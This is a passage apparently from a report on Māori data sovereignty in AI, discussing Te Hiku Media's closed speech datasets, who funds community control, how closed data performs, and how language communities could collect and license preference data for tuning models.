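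New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty, and its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. Kukutai concludes that Māori communities themselves may be the best defence.

Governments can still set rules for themselves. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025) reports that in October 2025 a group working for tribal leaders published a framework for Māori data in AI and urged government agencies to adopt it. An agency that did so could refuse to buy systems that didn't follow the framework, which might influence companies that want government contracts. Adopting the framework would not force an overseas company to retrain an existing model.

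Proving a breach is also difficult when a company keeps its training data secret, and once Te Hiku had shared its files, it could only ask for them back. Its strongest protection is therefore to withhold its speech model and the recordings used to train it. Developers who use its speech service send their audio to Te Hiku, which can cut off their access.

These controls work best for material that was never public. ChatGPT and Claude already write standard Māori fluently, so withholding ordinary written Māori now would achieve little. Regional dialects and elders' speech are scarcer online, so communities with good recordings of them still hold data that companies may want.

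Te Hiku may also want something from companies, because its leaders would like phones to come with Māori voice assistants and only a few companies control what comes on a phone. Kevin Scannell, a computer scientist who works on Irish, told the Pulitzer Center that a website that reads text aloud is not the same as having the tool on everybody's phone. If Te Hiku negotiated a partnership with one of these companies, the licence would be its opening position.

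### Who pays for control

Te Hiku could afford to keep its data closed because others paid for much of the work. According to Mahelona's slides, it had $15 million in funding. Its speech work began with a government grant in 2018, and a national science fund supported it from 2019. It was the only project in that round not led by a university. Nvidia let it buy chips at half price for its own computers in Kaitāia.

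The Waikato team paid Katipa with some of its money from Google, which Keegan says came without conditions. A Wellington company donated a year of web hosting and computing. After that year, someone else will have to pay for these services, possibly a tribe that becomes guardian of the voice.

Funders can undermine community control without meaning to. Creative Commons notes that funders often require grant holders to release their data under an open licence. A community that accepts such a grant gives up the right to refuse later users before it records anything. Funders can also support this work without requiring open data, as New Zealand's government did when it paid for Te Hiku's work while Te Hiku kept the data closed.

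Computing has become cheaper, and collecting text can be very cheap, as Vavanagi's US$20 cost shows. Training and running a speech recogniser for the public costs far more, and the expense continues after the grant ends.

### Do closed datasets fall behind?

Te Hiku increased its training data from about 400 to 5,000 hours without releasing it, and its error rate fell from 27 to 10 errors per 100 words. By a rule of thumb from Whisper's results across languages, a 12.5-fold increase in data should cut the rate only to about 14. Te Hiku also switched to a newer type of model, which may explain the larger drop.

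Whisper made far more errors in Māori than Te Hiku's recogniser, but on a different and faulty test, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Whisper also dates from 2022. A fair comparison would run Te Hiku's recogniser and the latest commercial ones on the same recordings, covering several dialects, and have Māori speakers check the transcripts.

Te Hiku keeps its data closed but shares it with partners it trusts. A researcher in the Cook Islands started from Te Hiku's Māori data and trained a speech recogniser for a related language to about 70% accuracy with only tens of hours of local speech.

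Te Hiku built its first recogniser on open software from Mozilla, whose open speech collection Mahelona compares to museums that took Indigenous artefacts. Jones, Mahelona and colleagues (2025), in *Kaitiaki*, argue that open data in particular harms Indigenous peoples, and a company publishing its own code is different from someone else publishing an elder's voice. A critic could still call Te Hiku's position inconsistent. Te Hiku would have found it much harder to begin if every organisation had kept its software as closed as Te Hiku keeps its recordings.

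A closed dataset probably lags if its guardian has few staff and no money for computing, because nobody else can improve it. Te Hiku had staff and money for computing, and its language has simple spelling and a fairly large number of speakers.

### Could these bodies collect preferences?

None of the groups described here reports having collected preference pairs to tune a model. Speakers elsewhere have supplied preference data without keeping control of it. The Basque research team released its volunteers' comparisons, and the Icelandic volunteers' choices went to OpenAI.

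Te Hiku's specialists already state a preference between whole models when they compare two versions of a speech recogniser on the same audio. If they also recorded which transcript they preferred for each clip, they would have preference pairs with little extra work.

Vavanagi may already have some preference data. About 9% of its sentences, or roughly 1,100, needed more than one Hula translation because reviewers found fault with one version before approving another. If the platform has kept the earlier versions, each could form a preference pair with the approved one. That would give more than twice the 500 labels that Galatolo and Beloucif's probe needed. The pairs would mostly reflect the taste of four people, though all four speak Hula, and a model's mistakes may differ from a translator's.

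Preference pairs need as much protection as recordings. A company could use them to make an avatar or a chatbot more appealing to a community that never agreed to have one. A licence should therefore specify which products the pairs may be used to improve, and the people who made the choices should be able to find out which products those are.
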